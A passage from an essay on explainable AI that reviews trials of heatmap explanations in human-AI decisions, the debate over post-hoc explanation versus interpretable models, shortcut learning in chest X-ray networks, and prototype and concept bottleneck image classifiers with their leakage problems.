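Several trials have measured decisions directly. Everyone in them saw an AI's predictions, but only some people also saw a heatmap of the image areas behind each prediction. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two such trials. In one, workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in electronic products. In the other, radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on X-rays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of neurosurgeons reading brain scans.

 

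The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians what was causing patients' respiratory failure. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models in the trial.

| Who decided | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% |
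| 113 radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 457 clinicians, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The figures for factory workers and radiologists are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on images with a fault or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

The factory result is the best evidence that post-hoc explanations can help. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them, and took no longer over each image. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. A heatmap suits this job well because it shows workers where to look and they can then see whether a component is missing, whereas a judge deciding bail has no similar way to check a prediction.

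The radiologists improved for a different reason. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the whole gain of 4.7 percentage points came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that false alarms fell from about 32 to 23 per 100 healthy images. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% versus 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% versus 57.7%). Hatherley and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that heatmaps make experts more likely to overrule an AI when it is wrong, but this was true of the factory workers and not the radiologists.

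More accurate decisions therefore don't always mean that people are catching more errors. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 images and radiologists respond to its advice at these rates. They would get about 79 images right with heatmaps and about 71 without, even though they would catch fewer of the AI's ten errors with heatmaps. If the rates stayed the same, heatmaps would raise accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. Anything that persuades people to accept a good model's advice will have a similar effect, whether or not it explains the model.

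Jabbour and colleagues tested how bad AI advice affects clinicians' accuracy. One of their biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust it. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two wasn't significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit from heatmaps, but most of the loss in accuracy remained when clinicians saw them.

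The heatmaps correctly showed signs of the model's bias in this case, but people failed to act on them. A GAM with the same bias would show a jump at 80 on its age curve, which might be easier to recognise than a coloured patch over the spine. But the apartment experiments give reason to doubt that a busy clinician would notice the jump, and nobody in the trial used such a model.

### Averages over many experiments

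The neurosurgeons' results are closer to what studies usually find. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps brought no significant improvement. Each surgeon saw the heatmaps last, so any benefit from practice should have made the heatmaps look better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the 51 studies it covers as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight is a survey in which 97 clinicians rated explanations, with no controlled test of their decisions.

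*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports the same pattern outside medical imaging. AI predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change that ability. An early analysis that pooled such experiments also found that people did better with an explained AI than without AI, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone.

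People working with a good model often decide less accurately than the model would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments, 106 according to MIT Sloan, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It was more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. For example, the Siemens workers without heatmaps scored 88.6%, seven points below what the factory would have got by accepting every prediction.

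That average may partly reflect how researchers design experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can't adapt how they work with an AI unless they have a chance to learn, and calls for experiments that include and test that learning. A clinician who sees six AI predictions in a survey never learns which were wrong, whereas one who uses a score for a year may find out where it fails. A readable score might also make it easier to see why. The experiments above hardly test this possibility.

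### The missing comparison

Testing Rudin's claim requires comparing decisions people make with an interpretable model to those they make with an equally accurate black box and its explanation. None of these experiments made that comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test post-hoc explanations, and the heatmap trials did not include an interpretable model. Bell and colleagues came closest, since their regression and random forest were both 87% accurate on the student data, but they tested understanding rather than decisions. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which ten clinicians compared an interpretable model with two post-hoc methods for predicting hospital admission with COVID-19. The clinicians favoured SHAP because it seemed simple, but they only rated the explanations and said how far they agreed with the predictions.

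Studies with clinicians are scarce. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, which found that almost half didn't evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

A suitable pair of models wouldn't be hard to find, since an explainable boosting machine predicts credit-line defaults about as well as the black boxes do. But equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, so researchers would need to choose cases on which both models give the same prediction, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did for most of their apartments. One group of loan officers would see the interpretable model's calculation, and another would see the black box's prediction with a SHAP chart. Comparing these groups with others given only a prediction, or no model, would show whether either display helped.

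The cases would have to include the kinds of error that Rudin's argument is about, such as a mistyped income or an important fact missing from the database. If the model were nearly always right, participants would do best by copying it, and the trial would mostly measure how often they did. It would also help if participants were about as accurate as the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied this situation to see whether explanations let a person and a model together outperform either one alone. Participants would need training on their display and feedback on earlier cases, so that the trial didn't just reward the more familiar format.

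Such a trial would also have to be large. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could estimate the benefit of heatmaps for biased models only to within about five percentage points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so narrowing it to two points would take about six times as many clinicians, or roughly 2,800, with the same number of cases each. Giving each clinician more cases would reduce that number somewhat. Bail decisions would be harder still to study, because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have reoffended. Researchers could test judges on the records of people the courts had released, but those people may differ from the defendants judges are least sure about.

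## What do defenders of post-hoc explanation answer?

Most defenders of post-hoc explanation concede that explanations only approximate what a black box computes, but argue that they can still be useful. Others defend black boxes without relying on explanations, because they think a well-tested model deserves trust even if no one understands it.

### Learning from false models

Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who argues that a device for understanding a black box doesn't have to represent it truthfully. Idealised models and thought experiments represent things falsely but still help scientists understand them. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that molecules take up no space and never attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law helps students understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire.

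LIME fits this description. Taken literally, its short weighted sum is false, because the features it leaves out have some influence. But it can still show the user which features matter most for cases similar to the one being explained. If that is enough for understanding, Rudin's point that explanations "must be wrong" is no reason to reject them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the comparison with scientific models but think that people who use such a model need to know its limits, and that explanations rarely make theirs clear. Engineers know where Newtonian physics fails, so they correct GPS satellites for the effects of general relativity. Someone who receives an explanation of a black box likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its accuracy is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a person who takes an insect for a bee because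 it has six legs and four wings. If she hears that it has only three wings, she will assume it lost one, but if she hears that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. A linear approximation based on the first change would wrongly imply that wings don't matter.

The age curve that researchers estimated for COMPAS's violence score shows how large such errors can be. At 20, each year lowers the raw score by 0.205, so a straight line fitted there predicts a fall of 2.05 by age 30. But the curve becomes much flatter just before 22, and the estimated fall is only 0.94. A man can use the line safely if he knows that it holds for less than two years, but otherwise he will expect more than twice the improvement he gets. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where those approximations hold.

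Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts much of this but argues that an explanation can be true within limits, provided that researchers acknowledge the limits and test what the explanation suggests. The main example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained neural networks to detect type 2 diabetes from sections of human pancreas. Explanations of the best model pointed mainly to alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, which was surprising because research on the disease had centred on insulin-producing beta cells. The analysis also suggested that fat cells might matter. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

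That measurement gave the finding its own evidence, so it no longer mattered whether the explanation had described the network correctly. A defendant who receives an explanation of his risk score has no such experiment to confirm it, and the court acts on the score within days. Oh's defence doesn't cover him, because it concerns models built for scientific discovery that researchers can examine freely, and it sets ethical questions aside.

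Oh narrowed the claim further in 2026, arguing with Jin that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model can only suggest how a disease might work. They added that the suggestion doesn't count as a serious hypothesis until theory or other evidence supports it. The defence therefore holds for scientists looking for ideas to test, but much less for a judge or a loan applicant.

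### Doctors rationalise too

Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. Hatherley and colleagues point out that hospitals rely on those reasons every day, even though they can be biased and make people overconfident. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard, and cite a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues on this double standard. Oh adds that researchers can examine a network's internal states systematically, which nobody can do with a surgeon's mind, so explanations of software may be easier to check than human ones. Oh also warns that anyone who distrusts both kinds of explanation would have to rely entirely on explicit if-then rules. Oh considers this result absurd, but Rudin recommends something close to it for bail decisions.

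One reply is that people can ask an expert follow-up questions and hold her accountable, but can do neither with a SHAP chart. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works can still say why she prescribed it, perhaps because it helped patients with similar symptoms. Other doctors can judge whether that is a good reason. They can also ask whether she considered the patient's kidneys, and she may change her mind. If she was negligent, she can lose her licence.

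The people who build a model are responsible for its faults. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) reports a similar reply by Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue that software malfunctions because people designed it badly, so others must be able to examine the technical details to fix it. This reply shows why black boxes need scrutiny, but not that the model must be readable, since investigators can question a company's engineers about either kind of model. Questioning a doctor further may also fail to reveal her reasoning, because she may invent her second answer as she did her first.

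People don't excuse every human rationalisation. In a note, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure because there is no money for it. The shortage is real and would be a good reason, but he is actually worried about how the change would affect his own role, and he would still say no if the organisation found the money. Similarly, if a loan applicant is told that her income is too low but the model rejected her for something else, a higher income would not change the decision. Whether a reason comes from a person or a program, anyone who plans to act on it needs it to be the one that determined the decision.

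The charge of a double standard also rests on the wrong comparison. It would matter if a hospital had to choose between a doctor's judgement and a black box, but Rudin compares a black box with a readable model. If the two models predict equally well, the fact that doctors rationalise their decisions is no reason to pick the black box.

### More than one black box problem

Hatherley and colleagues also reject what they call the silver bullet thesis, the idea that opacity is one problem with one solution. They borrow a list of three ethical problems from Maya Krishnan. Doctors who can't follow a model may not be justified in accepting its output, may not notice that it discriminates, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

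These problems can have different solutions. Evidence that a model is reliable can help justify accepting its output, even if nobody can explain how the model works. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which describe how a company designed the model, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the doctors who would use the model. A heatmap can be useful alongside this information even if it is inadequate alone.

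Some of the risks also have practical remedies. Developers can make users wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice, or record their own judgement before seeing it. The apartment experiments give some support for recording a judgement first, but the people it helped were using an interpretable model, so the remedy doesn't favour either side.

The argument that explanations serve several purposes is sound but limited, and it fits the mixed evidence. Heatmaps helped factory workers find defects, while SHAP was close to guessing on questions about small changes to the input. Developers should therefore test each kind of explanation on the job they want it to do, but that doesn't mean a hospital should choose a model that needs explaining. A readable score would also help with the problems on Krishnan's list, because a doctor can see which inputs it uses. Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations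 of black boxes have value, but they don't compare an explained black box with an equally accurate interpretable model.

### The X-ray network that recognised hospitals

Developers also defend explanations as a way to find faults before anyone uses a model, as LIME did with the wolf classifier. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that learned to use the hospital where an X-ray came from. However, heatmaps played too small a part in that study for it to fully support this defence.

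They trained the network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested it on new images from both and on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first figure is much higher than the others because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. At those rates, the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test. A network could rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

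In another experiment, they varied how strongly the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The contrast is large, though the Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

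The researchers used heatmaps only after training a second network to identify the hospital, and the heatmaps explained that network, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps showed that it relied strongly on the corners of the picture, where technicians place a metal token to mark left or right.

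A heatmap of the pneumonia network might not have revealed the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would therefore not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, and a heatmap centred on the lungs could have looked reassuring while the network was still doing so. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its ward images without error. The researchers discovered why only by looking at the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

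Tests on outside data exposed a similar fault in models that detect Covid-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. Grote thinks saliency maps can help developers spot glaring shortcuts, such as relying on markers on the image. It seems reasonable to use tests at other hospitals to detect faults and explanations to look for their causes.

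Rudin objects that explanations leave developers with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. This is a serious problem if a judge or doctor has to rely on the explanation in every case. It matters less to a developer, who can try several explanations, test them by covering the suspicious part of an image and running the model again, and discard any that turn out to be wrong.

### Trusting what works

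The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine doesn't usually require an understanding of how a treatment works. As Buijsman recounts, London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible theory that later proved false. London concludes that doctors should base their trust in a medical model on clinical trials, as they would with a drug. This is a defence of black boxes rather than of explanations, since a model that has passed its trials wouldn't need to be explained.

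Durán and Jongsma reached a similar view in 2021. They would base trust in a model on careful validation, robustness tests, its record in earlier use and expert judgement. They also argue that explanations can't make a black box transparent, because users would need a reason to believe the program that explains it, and explaining that program would take a third.

Buijsman replies that the regress can stop. A program that searches for a counterfactual, for instance, may be complicated, but anyone with access to the black box can check the counterfactual by entering the changed facts and seeing whether the result flips. Buijsman says the same of heatmaps, but that is too generous because some failed the test with random weights.

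Buijsman objects to London's comparison of diagnostic models to drugs because a model, unlike a drug, takes over part of the reasoning that leads to a prescription. Doctors can normally give reasons for that part. Buijsman thinks the model is more like an MRI scanner, whose workings people can explain in detail. But he admits that patients may trust doctors for their track record rather than their reasons, in which case London's comparison still has some force.

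Grote makes the more practical objection that a successful trial at one hospital is weaker evidence of success at another for a model than for a drug. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere, but a model's performance can change at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, labels or patients are different. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, however, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade.

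Readable models can fail in the same way. The SAPS II formula is public, yet it greatly overestimated deaths among more recent patients. Grote's objection is therefore a reason to keep testing any model after it moves to a new setting. A readable model also gives people a chance to find some errors without waiting for the test. A clinical trial might have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia model, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and seeing how many died.

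### A right to a justification

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) take neither side in *Justifiability and AI*. They think LIME and SHAP merely rationalise predictions, a criticism two of them had already made in a law article, but they don't think interpretable models have to replace black boxes everywhere.

Babic and colleagues distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from the reasons that would justify the act. In one of their examples, a man gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, because the blood service will test for it. That explains his act but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. They think that post-hoc methods are supposed to give the first kind of reason but don't, and that the people affected by a decision are mainly owed a justification. They compare this to an American appeals court, which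 asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't investigate the judge's psychology.

Suppose an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney. On this view, the hospital owes the patient a moral case for how it ranks people, rather than a list of feature weights. That case might refer to need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of healthy life, and might include a commitment that race will play no part. People would have to make the case, because Babic and colleagues doubt that software can settle which values should come first. They think justifications matter most for sensitive decisions about scarce resources. In less serious cases, those affected could apply for a justification.

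This would improve on many current practices, but we would still need to know what a model uses. The hospital's commitment about race concerns how the algorithm ranks patients, and a good argument for the ranking can't show that the hospital kept that commitment. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. So motives matter when they might be improper, and racial discrimination is a clear example.

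Another of their examples also counts against them. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust, since anyone who understood this one would trust it less. But that loss of trust is useful, because it would lead someone to delete the rule. In a black box, the same penalty could go unnoticed for years, since a review of outcomes would reveal it only if someone had recorded what patients drive.

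Babic and colleagues favour linear models and decision trees for critical decisions when developers can build good ones. But they consider images, genetic data and electronic health records too complex for such models. For health records this may be too pessimistic, given how well point scores predict deaths in intensive care.

### Grote's conditional case

Grote favours interpretable models in medicine, with reservations. Grote argues that opacity is harmful only when it gets in the way of a purpose, and that the two most important purposes are making sure a model works beyond its training data and helping doctors and models reach good decisions together. Saliency maps do little for either, since they cover one image at a time and show doctors "where to look but not what to see". Clinical trials help with the first purpose but encourage doctors to defer to the model, and good average performance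 doesn't guarantee that the model is right about a particular patient.

Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, the use of simple models such as decision trees, from a moderate kind that builds readable parts into a neural network. For medical images, Grote expects simple models to fall short and is more hopeful about the moderate kind. Whether these networks are less accurate than black boxes is an empirical question, and a new black box could always outperform them. Even then, Grote would prefer a model whose behaviour is well understood and stable across hospitals to one that performs superbly in some settings and fails badly in others.

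Grote knew of no evidence that the moderate approach reduces diagnostic errors or gives developers better control. The approach is also hard to distinguish from post-hoc explanation, since it isn't obvious why a map of important regions should be more faithful when it is built into a network's last layers than when a separate program adds it afterwards. Anyone claiming that the built-in map is more faithful would have to show that changing it changes the prediction.

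### Where the sides agree

Both sides want people to know the limits of an explanation. Oh asks researchers to say where an explanation departs from the model, and Rudin would call most explanations "summaries of predictions". They also agree that good performance on data like its training data is not enough reason to rely on a model. Hatherley and colleagues want hospitals to introduce AI cautiously and reversibly, train the staff who use it and keep checking its performance, all of which would also be sensible for a point score.

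Few dispute that a readable model should be used when it predicts as well as a black box. Babic and colleagues support using it, and none of the defences above gives a reason to prefer the black box. The disagreement is about problems for which nobody has yet built such a model, especially those involving images and text. Rudin thinks developers often don't try to build one because they assume it must be less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues would let doctors use the black box in the meantime, with explanations as one safeguard among several.

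## Can image classifiers be made interpretable by construction?

No model for classifying photographs or scans is as easy to follow as a point score. Researchers have instead built neural networks whose last steps people can follow, and these are often nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But those steps use scores that an ordinary network produces, and a score labelled "bone spur" or "sparrow's head" doesn't always measure the feature it is named after.

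### Why a few pixels are no use

Sparsity doesn't make an image classifier interpretable, because a pixel means nothing on its own. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a bird consists of 150,528 numbers, and nearly all of them change if the photographer moves slightly, even though the bird is the same.

Rudin therefore looked for another definition of interpretability for images, based on how experts explain difficult classifications to each other. A birdwatcher, for example, points to the head or the wing and says what it looks like. Rudin asked whether a network could work out its answer from such comparisons, so that the reasons it displays are part of the calculation. This constrains the network's architecture, the sequence of steps the data pass through, rather than the number of features.

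Rudin's example was a prototype network for recognising birds, which Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2018, five months before Rudin's essay, and the paper doesn't cite the essay. Rudin was therefore using an existing network as evidence for her argument, rather than one built in response to it.

### From patches to a weighted sum

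The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A standard image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers describing one patch of the photograph.
2. The prototype layer compares these cells with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from a patch of a training photograph.
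3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell and converts the squared distance d into a similarity score, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)). The tiny number ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.
4. For each species, the network multiplies the similarity scores by fixed weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954, while the best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447. If ε is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The user sees the matching patches side by side with their scores.

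Training needs only the species name for each photograph, so nobody has to mark heads or wings. The program adjusts the network to bring at least one patch of each photograph close to a prototype of the right species and keep all its patches far from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of that species, so people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights and pushes those between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero. This makes the network less likely to choose one species mainly because the picture doesn't look like another.

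Chen and colleagues built prototype networks from six standard image networks and compared each with the unmodified version. These are the accuracies on photographs cropped to the bird:

| Base network | Unmodified | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

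Adding prototypes improved the accuracy of the two weakest networks but lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points, or about 200 of the 5,794 test photographs. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues list this work among methods that "do not sacrifice accuracy". That description is a little generous, since the most accurate single network in the table has no prototypes.

Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. But the user then has to look at 30 prototypes per species, and combining three unmodified networks would probably have raised their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, the combined prototype network reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best other network that Chen and colleagues list. On a second task, recognising car models, single prototype networks were within three percentage points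 of the unmodified ones.

### Predicting through named concepts

Prototypes have no names, so the user has to work out what a matching patch has in common with the picture. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a network that first converts an image x into scores for a list of concepts c, then computes the answer y from those scores alone.

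The idea predates the dispute about black boxes. Koh and colleagues cite work from 2009 that recognised faces and animals through named attributes. Ordinary neural networks soon predicted more accurately, and Koh and colleagues say this led people to perceive a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They wanted models that a person could question and correct. This motive differs from Rudin's, whose essay they don't cite.

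They tested two tasks. In one, the network grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3, using ten findings that radiologists record, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The data include 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. In the other, it identifies the same 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. There are three ways to train the two halves of the model:

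- Independent training fits the first half to the concept labels and the second half to the true concepts. The halves meet only when the model makes predictions.
- Sequential training fits the first half in the same way, then fits the second half to the scores that the first half produces.
- Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising (error in y) + λ × (error in c). The number λ sets how much the concepts matter.

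| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over six points with the other methods. The knee task suits this kind of model unusually well because radiologists use the same findings to grade knees, whereas many diagnoses have no such list of findings.

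Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from the standard network after training, by fitting a simple model to its internal activity. The simple model got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If people know in advance which concepts they need, building them into the network seems to work better than searching for them afterwards.

The bottleneck also made the model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint model 48.2%. Both results are poor, but the attributes helped. Several species share each attribute, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training.

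The second half of the model determines how much of it a person can follow. It is a weighted sum for birds and a small neural network with two layers of 50 units for knees, so a doctor can read the ten findings but not easily see how the knee model combines them.

### A doctor corrects a finding

The main attraction of a bottleneck is that people can change a concept score and see a new answer. Suppose a model uses a weighted sum of two findings, each graded from 0 to 3:

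severity = 0.2 + 0.9 × joint narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, the first half of the model scores narrowing as 1 and bone spurs as 2, so the severity is 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.3. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and changes the 2 to a 0, which lowers the severity to 1.1. Unlike a judge using COMPAS, she doesn't have to guess how far to discount the prediction.

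Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctors took part, and the researchers assumed that every correction was right, so the gain in a clinic could be smaller. When all the findings were corrected, the independent model benefited most, because its second half had been trained on true findings.

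Correcting the concept scores doesn't always help. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing the scores with the true findings made the knee grades slightly less accurate. Corrections also helped less when the second half of the model was a weighted sum, the easiest form to read, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Concept whitening drops the bottleneck but still uses named concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a routine normalisation step inside a network with one that removes correlations between the layer's outputs, then rotates them so that example pictures of a concept score highest along one axis. In an early layer, for instance, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on a blue background. The network stays about as accurate as before, but they say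 the method only gives some insight into what the network is doing and doesn't make the whole calculation understandable. Of the papers on the three designs, only this one cites Rudin's essay, and it does so in its review of related work, as an example of one of two schools of thought, rather than in its introduction as a motive.

### When a score contains more than its name

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and small differences in it can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with a network that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts are useless for the task. But suppose the first half of the model has learned to produce these scores, and the second half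 answers "cat" whenever fur scores higher than tail:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Answer | Answer after correcting fur to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.95 | cat | cat |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.97 | dog | cat |

The model is always right, and anyone who reads the scores will see that it correctly found fur and a tail, but not that its answer depends on the second decimal place of those scores. If a user confirms that the dog has fur, the correction erases the hidden signal and the answer becomes wrong.

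*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found the same thing in the knee data by training models that could use only one of the ten findings. For the tenth finding, a model given the radiologist's true value had a typical error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, using only its own score for that finding, had an error of 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten. A single score labelled as one finding therefore contained nearly everything the network had extracted from the X-ray. With independent training the error was 0.79, close to the error with the radiologist's value, so there was no sign of leakage.

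Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps of the concept scores for birds. The score for wing pattern was sensitive to the whole bird, and the score for leg colour wasn't sensitive to the legs. This is weaker evidence, because such maps can mislead and they doubt that existing methods suit the purpose. But there is good reason to expect the result, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. A network can therefore recognise the species from its head and infer the colour of legs that are out of sight.

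Margeloiu and colleagues blamed leakage on joint training, in which the answer influences the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur without joint training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using data that contained no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to decide from those two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Since the true concepts were always "no", the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

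The reason is that a score reflects how close a picture is to counting as a four. A nine may come closer than a zero, so the two scores together contain some information about which digit it is. The network that produced the scores had never been trained to tell odd from even, so leakage can occur without a model learning to encode the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that in concept whitening, information about one concept leaked into the axes of others, even though the method had removed the correlations between the axes.

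Leakage can mislead users. In their Parkinson's disease example, a doctor may see that the score for "increased tremors" predicts the diagnosis very well and conclude that tremors themselves predict it. If the score leaks, there might be no link between tremors and the diagnosis in the data.

### Yes-or-no concepts and their limits

The obvious fix is to pass only a yes or a no for each concept to the second half of the model. In the example above, the cat and the dog would both become "fur: yes, tail: yes", and the model could only guess between them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirms this on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the answer. A model with ordinary scores still classified the cases accurately, but with yes-or-no concepts accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

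This repair can cost accuracy even where the concepts are informative. Havasi and colleagues traced part of the loss to the way models predict each concept separately. "Fur" and "scales" hardly ever occur together, but a model that predicts them one at a time can't use that fact. Their version predicts the concepts in sequence, each with the help of the earlier ones. They measured how often models got all 112 bird attributes right at once, and how often they got the species right:

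| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% looks worse than it is, because a model that gets each attribute right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 112 right for only about 3% of the photographs. Still, the other models in the table do far better on the same measure. Correcting concepts also improved the yes-or-no models, but it quickly made jointly trained models with ordinary scores less accurate. Some of those jointly trained models still gave wrong answers when every concept was correct.

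This is good evidence that a model can have honest concepts and lose little accuracy if the concepts are sufficient for the task, as they were in both of Havasi and colleagues' datasets. The second dataset came from hospital records, and the task was to calculate an early warning score defined by signs such as fever and low blood pressure. Predicting concepts in sequence again gave the best results there, though each round of training took about seven times as long.

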